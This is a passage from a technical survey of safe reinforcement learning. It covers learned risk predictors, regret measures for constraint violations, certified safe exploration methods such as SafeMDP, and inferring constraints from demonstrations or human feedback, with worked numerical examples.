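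The model helped more when the agent's observations were harder to interpret. With camera images instead of distance readings, CPO's return in PointGoal1 was 2.54 without the model and 8.13 with it. A network that has to learn what a hazard looks like from pixels probably benefits more from a separate signal about danger.

Mani and colleagues also tested which part of the design matters. When they gave CPO a single estimate of the risk under its current policy, it did no better than before, probably because its cost critic already contained this information. A distribution over steps, learned only from the current policy, did help. The full model, which also learns from recent earlier policies that visited a wider range of states, did best. The program stores only a fixed number of states and discards the oldest, because the behaviour of very old policies has little to do with what the agent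 would do now.

In the driving task, smaller bins gave better results, and lengthening the horizon helped up to about 50 steps. A model trained on PointButton1 sped up learning in PointGoal1 even when kept fixed, although a model trained on PointGoal1 itself gave better final performance. The fixed model also worked with other cost limits, since it predicts the distance to the next cost rather than whether the agent will exceed its limit.

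One acknowledged weakness is that the model rates the entrance to a long one-way track as safe because the unsafe state at the end is many steps away, even though an agent that enters cannot avoid reaching it. The table compares the model with a safety critic when failure is certain.

| Steps to failure | Critic, γ = 0.8 | Critic, γ = 0.99 | Ideal steps-to-cost output, Hₛ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
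| 5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 5–8 steps |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 17–20 steps |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | Same as no failure |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 0.13 | Same as no failure |

Mani and colleagues think that such tracks are rare for robots and other agents in risky settings. That seems right for a hand that drops a pen, but less so for slow failures. An electric car that has driven too far to reach a charger may run for another hour before it stops. Moldovan and Abbeel's return test would detect both the track and the car's range problem immediately, provided the agent knew the map and its rate of energy use.

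### How fast the chance of survival shrinks

EigenSafe avoids both the discount and the fixed horizon. Jang and colleagues start from the observation that, after many steps, a policy's chance of not having failed shrinks by nearly the same factor at each step, wherever the agent started:

P(no failure in t steps from state x) ≈ C φ(x) γᵗ

Here γ is the long-run survival factor per step, not a discount, and C is a constant. The function φ compares starting states. γ is the largest eigenvalue of the operator that moves survival probabilities one step forward, and φ is the corresponding eigenfunction.

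Suppose a robot is either far from a hazard or near it. When far, it stays far with probability 0.9 and moves near with probability 0.1. When near, it moves far with probability 0.5, stays near with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.2. The survival factor is about 0.974, and φ is 1 for far and 0.74 for near. A robot that starts far has a 7.6 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, and one that starts near has a 5.6 percent chance. Ordinary risk is 1 for both starts, but φ is higher for the safer one.

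To guide decisions, the network learns a version of φ for state-action pairs, written ψ(s, a). While the agent is safe, training minimises

(ψ(s′, a′) − γψ(s, a))²

and sets ψ(s′, a′) to 0 if the next state is a failure. The program learns γ at the same time. A further term keeps the highest value of ψ at 1, since otherwise a ψ of 0 everywhere would also minimise the loss.

The theory assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. Jang and colleagues say that this usually holds for realistic robots, but it doesn't hold for a car inside its braking distance or an agent on the one-way track. A state from which failure is inevitable should still get a value of 0, however far away the failure is, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the learned function is correct in these cases.

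One EigenSafe experiment used a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. A collision or a spill outside the pan counted as a failure. The training data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each step, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the program ranked them by ψ. In one run without this filter, ψ fell sharply when the robot gripped the bowl badly, some time before the almonds spilled.

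The program worked best when it chose the action with the tenth-highest rating. The robot was then safer over 20 trials than one that had imitated only the successful demonstrations. Higher-rated actions generally gave better results, but this pattern didn't hold when the program always chose the highest-rated one. Jang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates for actions unlike any in the data. If 50 estimates contain errors, the highest is more likely than the others to be too high.

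### Learning about danger requires failures

All the learned predictors need examples of failure, and these are scarce where the agent is usually safe. If the risk of failure in a state is 1 percent, an agent that visits it 20 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure, and a predictor trained on those visits would have no evidence of danger there. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that EigenSafe may overestimate safety early in online training and confuse safe regions with regions where it has little data.

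Failure examples can become even scarcer as an agent improves, because a memory that discards its oldest entries will contain fewer failures. The steps-to-cost model may then gradually lose the examples from which it learned where the danger was. Gao and colleagues use a memory of unsafe states, which addresses part of this problem, but it can include only states the agent has already visited.

Zhang and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a critic treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. Both errors are possible because a network's estimate for a rarely visited state depends on its training examples from other states. Pretraining on deliberate collisions can make the critic overestimate the danger across a whole region, and a long run of safe episodes can make it underestimate the danger in the next region.

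An agent that underestimates a danger will eventually enter the state, fail and receive the missing label, but one that overestimates it stays away and never discovers the mistake, like the agent at the river that gave up the bridge after two early falls. A filter that blocks risky actions makes overestimates more persistent. The steps-to-cost model leaves the agent free to try the action, so the agent can correct its estimate but may also fail.

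## Counting failures during training

As in the cliff experiment, a test of an agent's final policy doesn't reveal its failures during training. Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes and have 100 accidents. One has them all in its first 1,000 episodes, while the other has about one in every 100 episodes throughout. The damage is the same, but the first agent's final policy looks safe and the second agent's still fails about 1 percent of the time. A third agent might have 5,000 accidents early on and then none, and its final policy would look just as safe as the first agent's. Comparing training methods therefore requires one measure for the final policy and another for the harm done during training.

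### Total failures, cost rate and violation regret

The simplest measure during training is the total number of failures, which Mani and colleagues counted in the pen task. It suits tasks where all failures do about the same damage. Because the total grows with the length of training, it's a fair way to compare agents only if they trained for the same length of time.

The cost rate is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. It accounts for runs of different lengths, but a researcher can lower it by training for longer. If the first agent's episodes last 100 steps and each accident costs 1, the same 100 accidents give a cost rate of 1 per 1,000 steps after 1,000 episodes and 0.1 per 1,000 steps after 10,000.

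Theoretical work mostly uses violation regret, which counts only the cost above the limit. If the agent follows the policy πₖ in episode k and the limit is d, its violation regret over K episodes is

R(K) = Σ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d), summed over k = 1, …, K

J_c is an expected cost, so an agent can have no violation regret and still fail often. At the river with a limit of 0.05, the expected cost of an agent that takes the bridge half the time never exceeds the limit, but the agent falls about 50 times in 1,000 episodes. Researchers can calculate expected costs in a proof or a small simulation, but on a real robot they usually have to count failures instead.

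### Why signed sums mislead

Many proofs bound the plain sum of J_c(πₖ) − d, without replacing negative terms with zero. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the expected costs of ten successive policies alternate between 0.2 and 0. Five policies exceed the limit by 0.1 and five fall below it by 0.1, so the signed regret is 0, even though the excesses add up to 0.5. An algorithm could continue like this forever, breaking the limit in every second episode, and still have a signed regret of zero.

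The primal-dual agent at the river did this when it alternated between the bridge and the road. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call the signed sum weak regret and the sum of the excesses strong regret. They object to the weak version because driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the one before. The objection is weaker for harms that add up, such as wear.

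A regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average per episode tends to zero. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Efroni and colleagues showed in 2020 that algorithms based on the linear program achieve sublinear bounds without cancelling. The Lagrangian algorithms they analysed achieve them only with cancelling, because their policies oscillate.

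To stop the oscillation, Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ (H(π) + λ²/2)

H is the policy's entropy, which increases as the policy spreads its choices more evenly, and τ is a small weight. The entropy makes one mixture of actions better than all the others. The algorithm minimises over λ, so the second term pulls the multiplier towards zero and damps its swings. At the river with τ = 0.0001, the only solution is to take the bridge about 53 percent of the time. The expected cost is then 0.053, slightly above the limit of 0.05. A smaller τ reduces the excess, and a designer can also offset it by tightening the limit, here to 0.047.

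They prove that the strong regret of their algorithm grows no faster than K^0.93, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin. The share of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by any fixed amount therefore tends to zero, but possibly very slowly. The bound on the average excess per episode shrinks as K^−0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. For the linear-program methods, whose strong regret grows as K^0.5, halving it takes four times as many.

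In simulations, the algorithm did better than this bound suggests. The test environment had five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. Its reward conflicted with its constraint, which was necessary for oscillation to occur. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout, while the modified method's oscillations died down. Changing the learning rate affected the frequency of the ordinary method's oscillations but not their size. The ordinary method did better on weak regret, however. These results do not test the theorem, because Müller and colleagues chose the settings by trial. With the settings from the proof, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

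### Counting the excess at every step

A low cost at one step can also offset a violation at another step in the same episode. If the threshold is 0.5 per step and the agent incurs costs of 0.9 and then 0.1, the total is 1.0, which is the amount allowed for two steps. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) instead add up max(0, c(s) − b) over every step of training, where c(s) is the cost of the state and b is the threshold. In the example, the first step adds 0.4 and the second adds 0.

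Their algorithm starts by treating every state and action as safe. Before each episode, it marks a state as unsafe if the estimated cost, minus a margin for uncertainty, still exceeds the threshold. It then works backwards, marking any state in which every action has been seen to lead to a marked state. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those that avoid all marked states. The agent learns that a state is dangerous by entering it, usually several times because the cost readings are noisy.

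The total violation grows at most as √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. But if the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the total stays below a fixed bound of the order of

S/g + S²AH²

however long training lasts, with A actions and episodes of H steps. The first term makes sense because it takes roughly 1/g² noisy readings to detect an excess of g, and each reading adds g to the total, which comes to 1/g per state. The second matches the number of transitions that the agent may have to discover, S²AH, times the H steps of an episode that each discovery can spoil.

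A fixed bound can still be very large. With 36 states, 4 actions and 32 steps per episode, the second term is about 5.3 million. The violation can't exceed 1 per step, so the bound, taken literally, gives no information until the agent has trained for more than 165,000 episodes.

### Why zero failures requires prior knowledge

Suppose two rivers look the same, but one has a sound bridge and the other has a bridge that collapses under anyone who steps on it. The agent's experience is identical at both until it steps onto the bridge, so a training method that sends it across the sound bridge also sends it onto the unsound one. If the method makes random choices, the probability that the agent tries the bridge is still the same at both rivers. A method that keeps the chance of failure below 5 percent at every possible river must therefore leave a sound bridge untried in more than 95 percent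 of its training runs.

An agent could avoid failures during training by never doing anything new, but only if it knew that what it was already doing was safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) point out that an agent needs at least one state and action known to be safe in order to have an acceptable first move. It also needs some regularity in how safety varies, so that it can infer something about the safety of states it hasn't visited.

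Yang and colleagues prove a version of the second point. They define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which all states meet the constraint and every next state possible under the agent's model is also in the zone. Once the agent has found the largest such zone under its present model, it can expand the zone only if data from inside change the model's predictions outside, which requires some kind of continuity assumption. No such assumption holds at the two rivers, because what the agent learns on the bank gives it no information about the bridge.

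### How a safe set grows

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) closes both gaps by assumption. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe. Every state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must stay in states where that value is at least a threshold h. It can take noisy measurements of the value of the state it's in. The value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, where L is a known Lipschitz constant. The agent also knows exactly where each action leads.

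Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

1. For each state, calculate an interval, from l to u, that contains the true safety value with high probability. The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from measurements nearby and gives a margin of error.
2. Certify a state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h. Even the fastest possible decline between the two would then leave s above the threshold.
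3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one move from the set and can return through certified states.
4. Within the safe set, find the states where a measurement as high as u would certify something new. Go to the one with the widest interval, along the shortest safe path, and measure its value.

The algorithm stops when no such state is left or their intervals are all narrow enough.

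Suppose a rover explores a corridor of cells one metre apart, starting in cell 0. The safety value is the firmness of the ground, the threshold is 0, and L is 1 per metre. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each cell's interval comes only from measurements in that cell, with a margin of 0.2.

| Cell measured | Reading | Interval | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.5 | Cells 0 and 1 |
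| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | Cells 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | Cells 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Cells 0 to 3 |

The first measurement already certifies cell 2, since 2.1 − 2 is above 0, but the rover adds only cells that are one move away. In cell 3, even the top of the interval is below 1, so no measurement there could certify cell 4, and exploration ends. If the firmness of cell 4 is 0.1, the cell is safe, but the rover never enters it. If the rover could drive down a ledge between cells 1 and 2 but not climb back up, step 3 would stop it at cell 1, however firm the ground beyond, because it could not return. Moldovan and Abbeel's return test would stop it for the same reason.

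Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. They also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent certifies every state that any algorithm could safely reach at the chosen accuracy. The proof requires a known limit on how irregular the safety function is.

The SafeMDP experiment simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using height data with a resolution of one metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a more cautious limit of 25. The rover avoided a crater it couldn't have left and explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. It soon got stuck when the algorithm didn't check that it could return, and it drove into the crater and attempted an unsafe move when the algorithm ignored the slope limit. When the algorithm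 chose the most uncertain safe location to measure, regardless of whether this could enlarge the safe set, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small area.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires intervals of √β standard deviations on each side, where β is at least 300 γ log³(t/δ) after t measurements, and γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about the terrain. With t = 525, δ = 0.05 and γ as low as 1, that is about 490 standard deviations. The uncertainty about heights before any measurement was 10 metres, so a rover with such intervals would never have certified a move. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 instead, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, the true value of any one state then falls below its interval about 8 percent of the time. They say they wanted to show safety empirically with less conservative settings, so the experiment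 measures the rover's safety but doesn't prove it.

SafeMDP maps the safe area without trying to earn reward. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, adds a second phase in which the agent learns to maximize its reward while staying inside the certified area. The algorithm also keeps an optimistic set of states that might still be safe. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and its final policy is close to optimal. In a variant, the agent can stop mapping early to pursue reward, and the guarantees still hold.

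Gaussian processes are also slow, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace them with a weighted average of all measurements within a fixed distance λ. Each new measurement changes only the sums stored for nearby states, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent already has. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ and reaches a near-optimal policy in finite time. Unlike the Gaussian process approach, their method needs no limit on the function's irregularity beyond the Lipschitz constant.

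Averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to Lλ, which more data can't remove. In the corridor, with λ at half a metre, the margin would always exceed 0.5. A reading of 1.5 in cell 2 would then give a lower end below 1.0, and the rover would stop there instead of going on to cell 3. In tests on grid worlds and Martian terrain, the algorithm still found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in much less time, and Murali and colleagues report no violations.

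### Knowing part of the environment

In all three methods, the agent knows for certain where each action leads. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, allow random transitions but assume the agent knows their probabilities. The agent does not know the rewards or costs, but it has a safe baseline policy that may earn little reward.

In round k, the agent follows the baseline for h steps and updates its averages for each state-action pair. It then adds a margin of error to both the rewards and the costs, which makes it optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. With these estimates, it solves the linear program for constrained MDPs and follows the resulting policy for (k − 1)h steps. The baseline therefore takes up 50% of the second round but 1% of the hundredth.

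Zheng and Ratliff prove that every policy the agent uses meets the cost limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the reward lost over T steps grows roughly as T^0.75. The guarantee covers only the long-run average cost, and the margins shrink slowly. With 100 state-action pairs, one constraint, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 steps of experience, the agent must try an action about 8,800 times to know its cost to within 0.05. Early on, the pessimistic cost estimates may be so high that the linear program has no solution. In practice, they keep running the baseline until it has one, and they leave a full proof for this first round to future work.

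AlwaysSafe, a 2021 algorithm by Simão, Jansen and Spaan, relies on a different kind of partial knowledge, a compact model of only the features of the environment that matter for safety. For an electric car that mustn't run flat, these might be the charge, the distance left and the energy used per kilometre. An agent with a reliable model of these features can calculate a policy's expected cost before trying it, even if it knows nothing yet about traffic or which route is fastest. This makes training safe without assuming that safety varies smoothly, but someone has to know which features matter and how they behave.

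### Bounding the error of the model

When the exact transitions are unknown, a limit on the model's error may be enough. Like Thomas and colleagues, Yang and colleagues assume that the true next state is always in the set their model predicts. The earlier example of a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s shows how exploration then works. Suppose the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², but the agent knows only that the deceleration is between 3 and 7 m/s². To be safe in the worst case, it must start braking 67 metres from the wall, although 40 would do. If it learns from braking there that the deceleration is between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², it can wait until 42 metres after that.

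A better model enlarges the feasible zone, and exploring the larger zone supplies data that improves the model. The method of Yang and colleagues alternates between refining the model and enlarging the zone until neither can improve, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. They prove that the zone never shrinks and that the process converges. Finding the best model at each round is equivalent to an NP-hard problem, so the practical version uses a simpler test to decide which transitions to rule out. The test may miss some transitions that could be excluded, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary but not less safe. In experiments on classic control tasks, the method reached the equilibrium within a few rounds and never violated a constraint. The theory applies to deterministic environments, and in practice its value depends on whether the starting model includes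 the environment's true dynamics.

Checking a policy against every possible model is rarely feasible when the states are continuous. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of models at random and require each new policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. If one of the models is close enough to the real environment, the policy is safe there too. The number of models M that makes this likely is

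M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model. The exponent φ is larger the closer the match has to be. With B = 1, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 12 models for one state variable, about 1,200 for four and about 10 million for ten.

Vignola and colleagues accept that this worst-case number can be large but report that far fewer models were enough in practice. Their proof applies to Gaussian process models and requires a prior model good enough to identify at least one safe policy. It guarantees that each policy meets the limit on expected cost and that the agent finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. For larger problems they use an ensemble of neural networks, which they tested in Safety Gym, in another simulated benchmark and on a real robot. The proof doesn't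 extend to the ensemble, so the evidence for its safety comes from these tests.

### Starting from a safe policy

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, switches to its cautious policy when a pessimistic forecast puts the budget at risk. The forecast charges the agent for its ignorance by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. In the proof, this multiple is

C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) β/σ

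where C̄ is at least the largest possible cost, β scales the model's intervals and σ is the noise in the environment. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the multiple is about 3,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 3 units of cost in a single step, so an agent with a small budget has to hand over control almost everywhere until its model is very accurate.

The agent does its riskier learning in a simulator built from its own data. An episode there ends wherever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return that policy would get from that point. This ending is a sink state, but it represents a switch to the cautious policy, whereas most sink states for safety represent damage. The agent learns to avoid it wherever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm with no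 multiplier.

SOOPER's safety proof covers the expected cost of each episode and assumes that the model's intervals contain the true dynamics. The experiments use neural networks as the model, and nobody has proved that their intervals are wide enough to meet this assumption. The evidence for SOOPER's safety in practice is therefore experimental. It was safer and earned more reward than the compared methods in Safety Gym and a second benchmark, and it also worked on real hardware.

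A safe policy is most useful if it stays well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.02 and no policy can cost more than 1. An agent could then try an unknown policy in 3 percent of its episodes and still meet the limit on average, even if the unknown policy always failed. If the safe policy had an expected cost of exactly 0.05, trying a policy that always failed in any share of episodes would push the average above the limit.

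*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens as this knowledge disappears. The agent has several objectives, such as speed and low energy use, and doesn't know the transitions, rewards or costs in advance. Its limits apply to expected cost, either over a whole episode or at single steps. If the agent starts with a policy that stays strictly below every limit, and knows that policy's cost, then with high probability every policy it tries meets the limits. The gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it.

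If the agent has a safe policy but doesn't know the policy's costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If it has no safe policy and doesn't know the costs, it first has to find a safe policy by trial. Li and colleagues prove that in this second case the total violation stays below a constant, however long training continues.

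## When unsafe states are unlabelled or mislabelled

The constant bound of Li and colleagues, like every count of violations, covers only harms that the cost signal registers. A harm that neither ends the episode nor carries a cost adds nothing to the total, so an agent can cause it in every episode and still appear perfectly safe.

Suppose the road at the river runs through a nesting ground, and the designer forgot to assign a cost to trampling nests. If the limit on falls is d, the best policy takes the road in a fraction 1 − 10d of episodes, which is half of them when d = 0.05 and all of them when d = 0. A stricter limit on falls therefore leads the agent to destroy more nests, because the constraint drives it away from the labelled harm and towards whatever else is available.

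Kushwaha and colleagues mention two benchmark suites, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, that test for side effects and specification errors. Benchmark makers can test for these because they know which harm they left out of the reward, but someone designing a new task usually doesn't know which harms their reward omits.

### Meeting the limit and doing the harm

A harm's label can also be too coarse, as with the 0-or-1 cost of Mani and colleagues. For example, a warehouse robot might incur a cost of 1 for each contact, with a limit of 10 per shift. The table compares two policies.

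| | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves brushed per shift | 12 | 7 |
| People struck per shift | 0 | 1 |
| Cost per shift | 12 | 8 |
| Within the limit of 10? | No | Yes |

The fast policy stays well within its limit even though it injures someone on every shift, while the slow policy exceeds the limit by scratching paint.

A Lagrangian method would make this worse. Its multiplier would rise under the slow policy, pushing the robot towards the fast one, and then fall towards zero, removing the only deterrent. A safety critic trained on the same labels would predict the next contact but not whether it will be with a shelf or a person. The designer could add a second cost for striking people, with its own limit of 0, but the robot's software would then have to distinguish the two kinds of contact.

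### Dangers the sensors can't show

An agent may be unable to avoid harm even when its cost signal is correct. Suppose a delivery van's camera can't distinguish a wet road from an icy one, and one wet-looking morning in ten is icy. At full speed the van always skids on ice and never on water, and each skid has a cost of 1. The van's best estimate of the cost of driving at full speed on a wet-looking road is 0.1, although the true cost is 1 on icy mornings and 0 on the others. More experience makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help the van tell which roads are icy.

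If the limit on the average cost is 0.1, the van may drive at full speed every morning and skid whenever there is ice. If the limit is 0, it has to drive slowly on all ten mornings. With a thermometer, it might have to slow down only on the icy one. The robot whose state leaves out its motor's temperature has the same problem, and no change to the cost function solves it.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

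If a designer can't specify the cost, a program may be able to learn it from someone who already behaves safely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. There is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so the agent learns to take that bridge, which is quicker. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer route over the upper bridge. Since the detour lowers the expert's reward, a program can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

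The method uses the expert's trajectories and a simulator that has the right reward but lacks the constraint. It assumes that the expert follows a permitted trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(β r(τ)) and never follows a forbidden one. Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and β measures how consistently the expert picks the better option. Following *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the method then looks for the constraint that makes the expert's trajectories most likely.

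Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 3, the upper bridge has a reward of 1, and β is 1. If both are permitted, the expert takes the upper bridge with probability e / (e³ + e), or about 0.12. The chance of ten such crossings in a row is then less than one in a billion, compared with 1 if the lower bridge is forbidden.

For larger problems, Anwar and colleagues train a network ζ(s, a) whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. It maximises

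L = mean over demonstrations of [β r(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Z

Here ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over the steps of τ, and Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) over all possible trajectories. In practice, the algorithm trains an agent under the current constraint and compares it with the expert. It raises ζ where the expert went and lowers it where the agent went, so the changes cancel where the agent and expert behave alike. It then retrains the agent under the new constraint.

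Choosing constraints by likelihood alone tends to forbid too much. Suppose there is also a harmless third route with a reward of 0. If only the lower bridge is forbidden, the chance that all ten crossings use the upper bridge is about 4 percent. Forbidding the third route as well raises it to 100 percent, even though the expert avoided that route only because it was slow. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the network for forbidding less, which favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

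The opposite error, treating an unsafe state as safe, is harder to correct. If a second lion occupied the third route, the expert would behave the same way, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence about that lion. This matters when someone reuses the constraint. Anwar and colleagues show that learned constraints can transfer to agents with other bodies or rewards, but a new reward may make the third route attractive for the first time.

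The method also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a related approach, in which the learned constraint is the function c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), the cost of the learner's policy minus the cost of the expert's. This constraint can pick up any consistent difference between the two policies. If the expert takes the upper bridge for the view, for example, the constraint can wrongly mark the lower bridge as unsafe.

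### Learning from safe behaviour only

Most of these methods infer the constraint while the agent explores, so the agent may violate it. Others learn from recorded data that include unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations, together with hypothetical violations.

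The CF-KKT program first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the outcome. The program treats the altered version as unsafe if its predicted return, including an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than the original's. The reasoning is that an optimal expert would have chosen the higher return if the constraint had allowed it.

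For each such stretch, the loss is

max(m − c̄, 0)²

where c̄ is the average learned cost over the stretch and m is a positive margin. A second loss applies to the expert's own steps. It penalises any positive cost there, and also any place where the expert passed up a small gain in reward that the learned constraint doesn't explain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and an optimal expert, every alternative that earns more reward than the expert's behaviour contains at least one forbidden step. But the loss raises the average cost of the whole segment, so harmless steps before the violation can also look unsafe. If the learned model is inaccurate away from the demonstrations, an alternative may wrongly appear to earn more reward, and the method then forbids behaviour the expert had no reason to choose.

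CF-KKT predicted the unsafe areas of four simulated mazes more accurately than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe policies. The overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Simulated robots were then trained with the learned constraints. On BlockedAnt, the number of violating steps in a 1,000-step episode fell from 82 with ICSDICE to 15 with CF-KKT, and the return rose slightly. Violations fell on all five robot tasks, by between 35 and 97 percent, but on some of them the return fell too.

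A simpler test in BlockedAnt shows the direction of the errors. The robot had to stay to the right of a line at −3, and that number was the only part of the constraint left to learn. A version of the method given this form of constraint put the line at −2.05, which wastes reward by ruling out almost a full unit of safe ground. ICSDICE put it at −3.99, which treats almost a full unit of unsafe ground as safe, so the robot can cross the true line without any recorded cost.

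### Learning a cost from judgments

Demonstrations aren't always available, for instance when a robot's body differs from a person's. It may be easier to watch the agent and judge whether its behaviour was acceptable. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) divide each trajectory into segments and ask an evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The cost limit is known, but the program must learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each state-action pair.

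If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of p over its steps. Fitting this product directly to the labels makes the training signal unstable because the product becomes tiny over long segments. With p = 0.99 at every step, a 1,000-step segment has only a 0.00004 probability of being safe. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. Its loss is −log p for each step of a safe segment and −log(1 − p) for each step of an unsafe one.

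The best solution is the share of a pair's appearances that fall in safe segments:

p(s, a) = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

The learned cost is 1 if this share, p, is below one half. Suppose a car starts its first four episodes in the same parking space and crashes in three of them. If each episode is one segment, p is 0.25 for the parking space, so the program marks it unsafe.

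Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback and correct labels, these errors can only make the learned cost too high, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The guarantee fails if an evaluator overlooks a danger. More data or shorter segments should make the false alarms rarer, but only single-step segments eliminate them for certain, and those take the most work to label.

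The tests used single-step segments for the driving tasks and for the Safety Gymnasium tasks with small obstacles. An untrained driver was so unsafe that every longer segment would have been marked unsafe. In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, the method came within about 80 percent of the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. A script with access to the true cost gave all the feedback, so the experiments don't show how human mistakes would affect the method.

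### When the limit is unknown too

An evaluator often judges the whole course of events rather than whether any one state was unsafe. Briefly leaving the lane to avoid a pothole may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed in bad weather. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) therefore learns both the cost and how much of it is acceptable. Each label records only whether the agent had broken the constraint by a certain point in the episode.

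The network reads the trajectory step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the agent hasn't yet broken the constraint, and training fits this product to the labels with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The learned cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If three steps have factors of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.25, their costs are about 0.02, 0.02 and 1.39, so the third step accounts for most of the total cost.

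The designer chooses the share of episodes that must be acceptable, here 90 percent, which limits the expected learned cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 95 percent of a policy's episodes each have a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the rest each have a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 95 percent, which meets the 90 percent requirement, but the expected cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

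Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, and the average cost of the final policies was below 25 in all of them. The comparison with Chirra and colleagues' method, which knew the limit, was mixed:

| Task | Method | Reward | True cost | Labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | Chirra and colleagues | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 |
| CarCircle1 | TraCeS | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
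| Walker2d | Chirra and colleagues | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 |
| Walker2d | TraCeS | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

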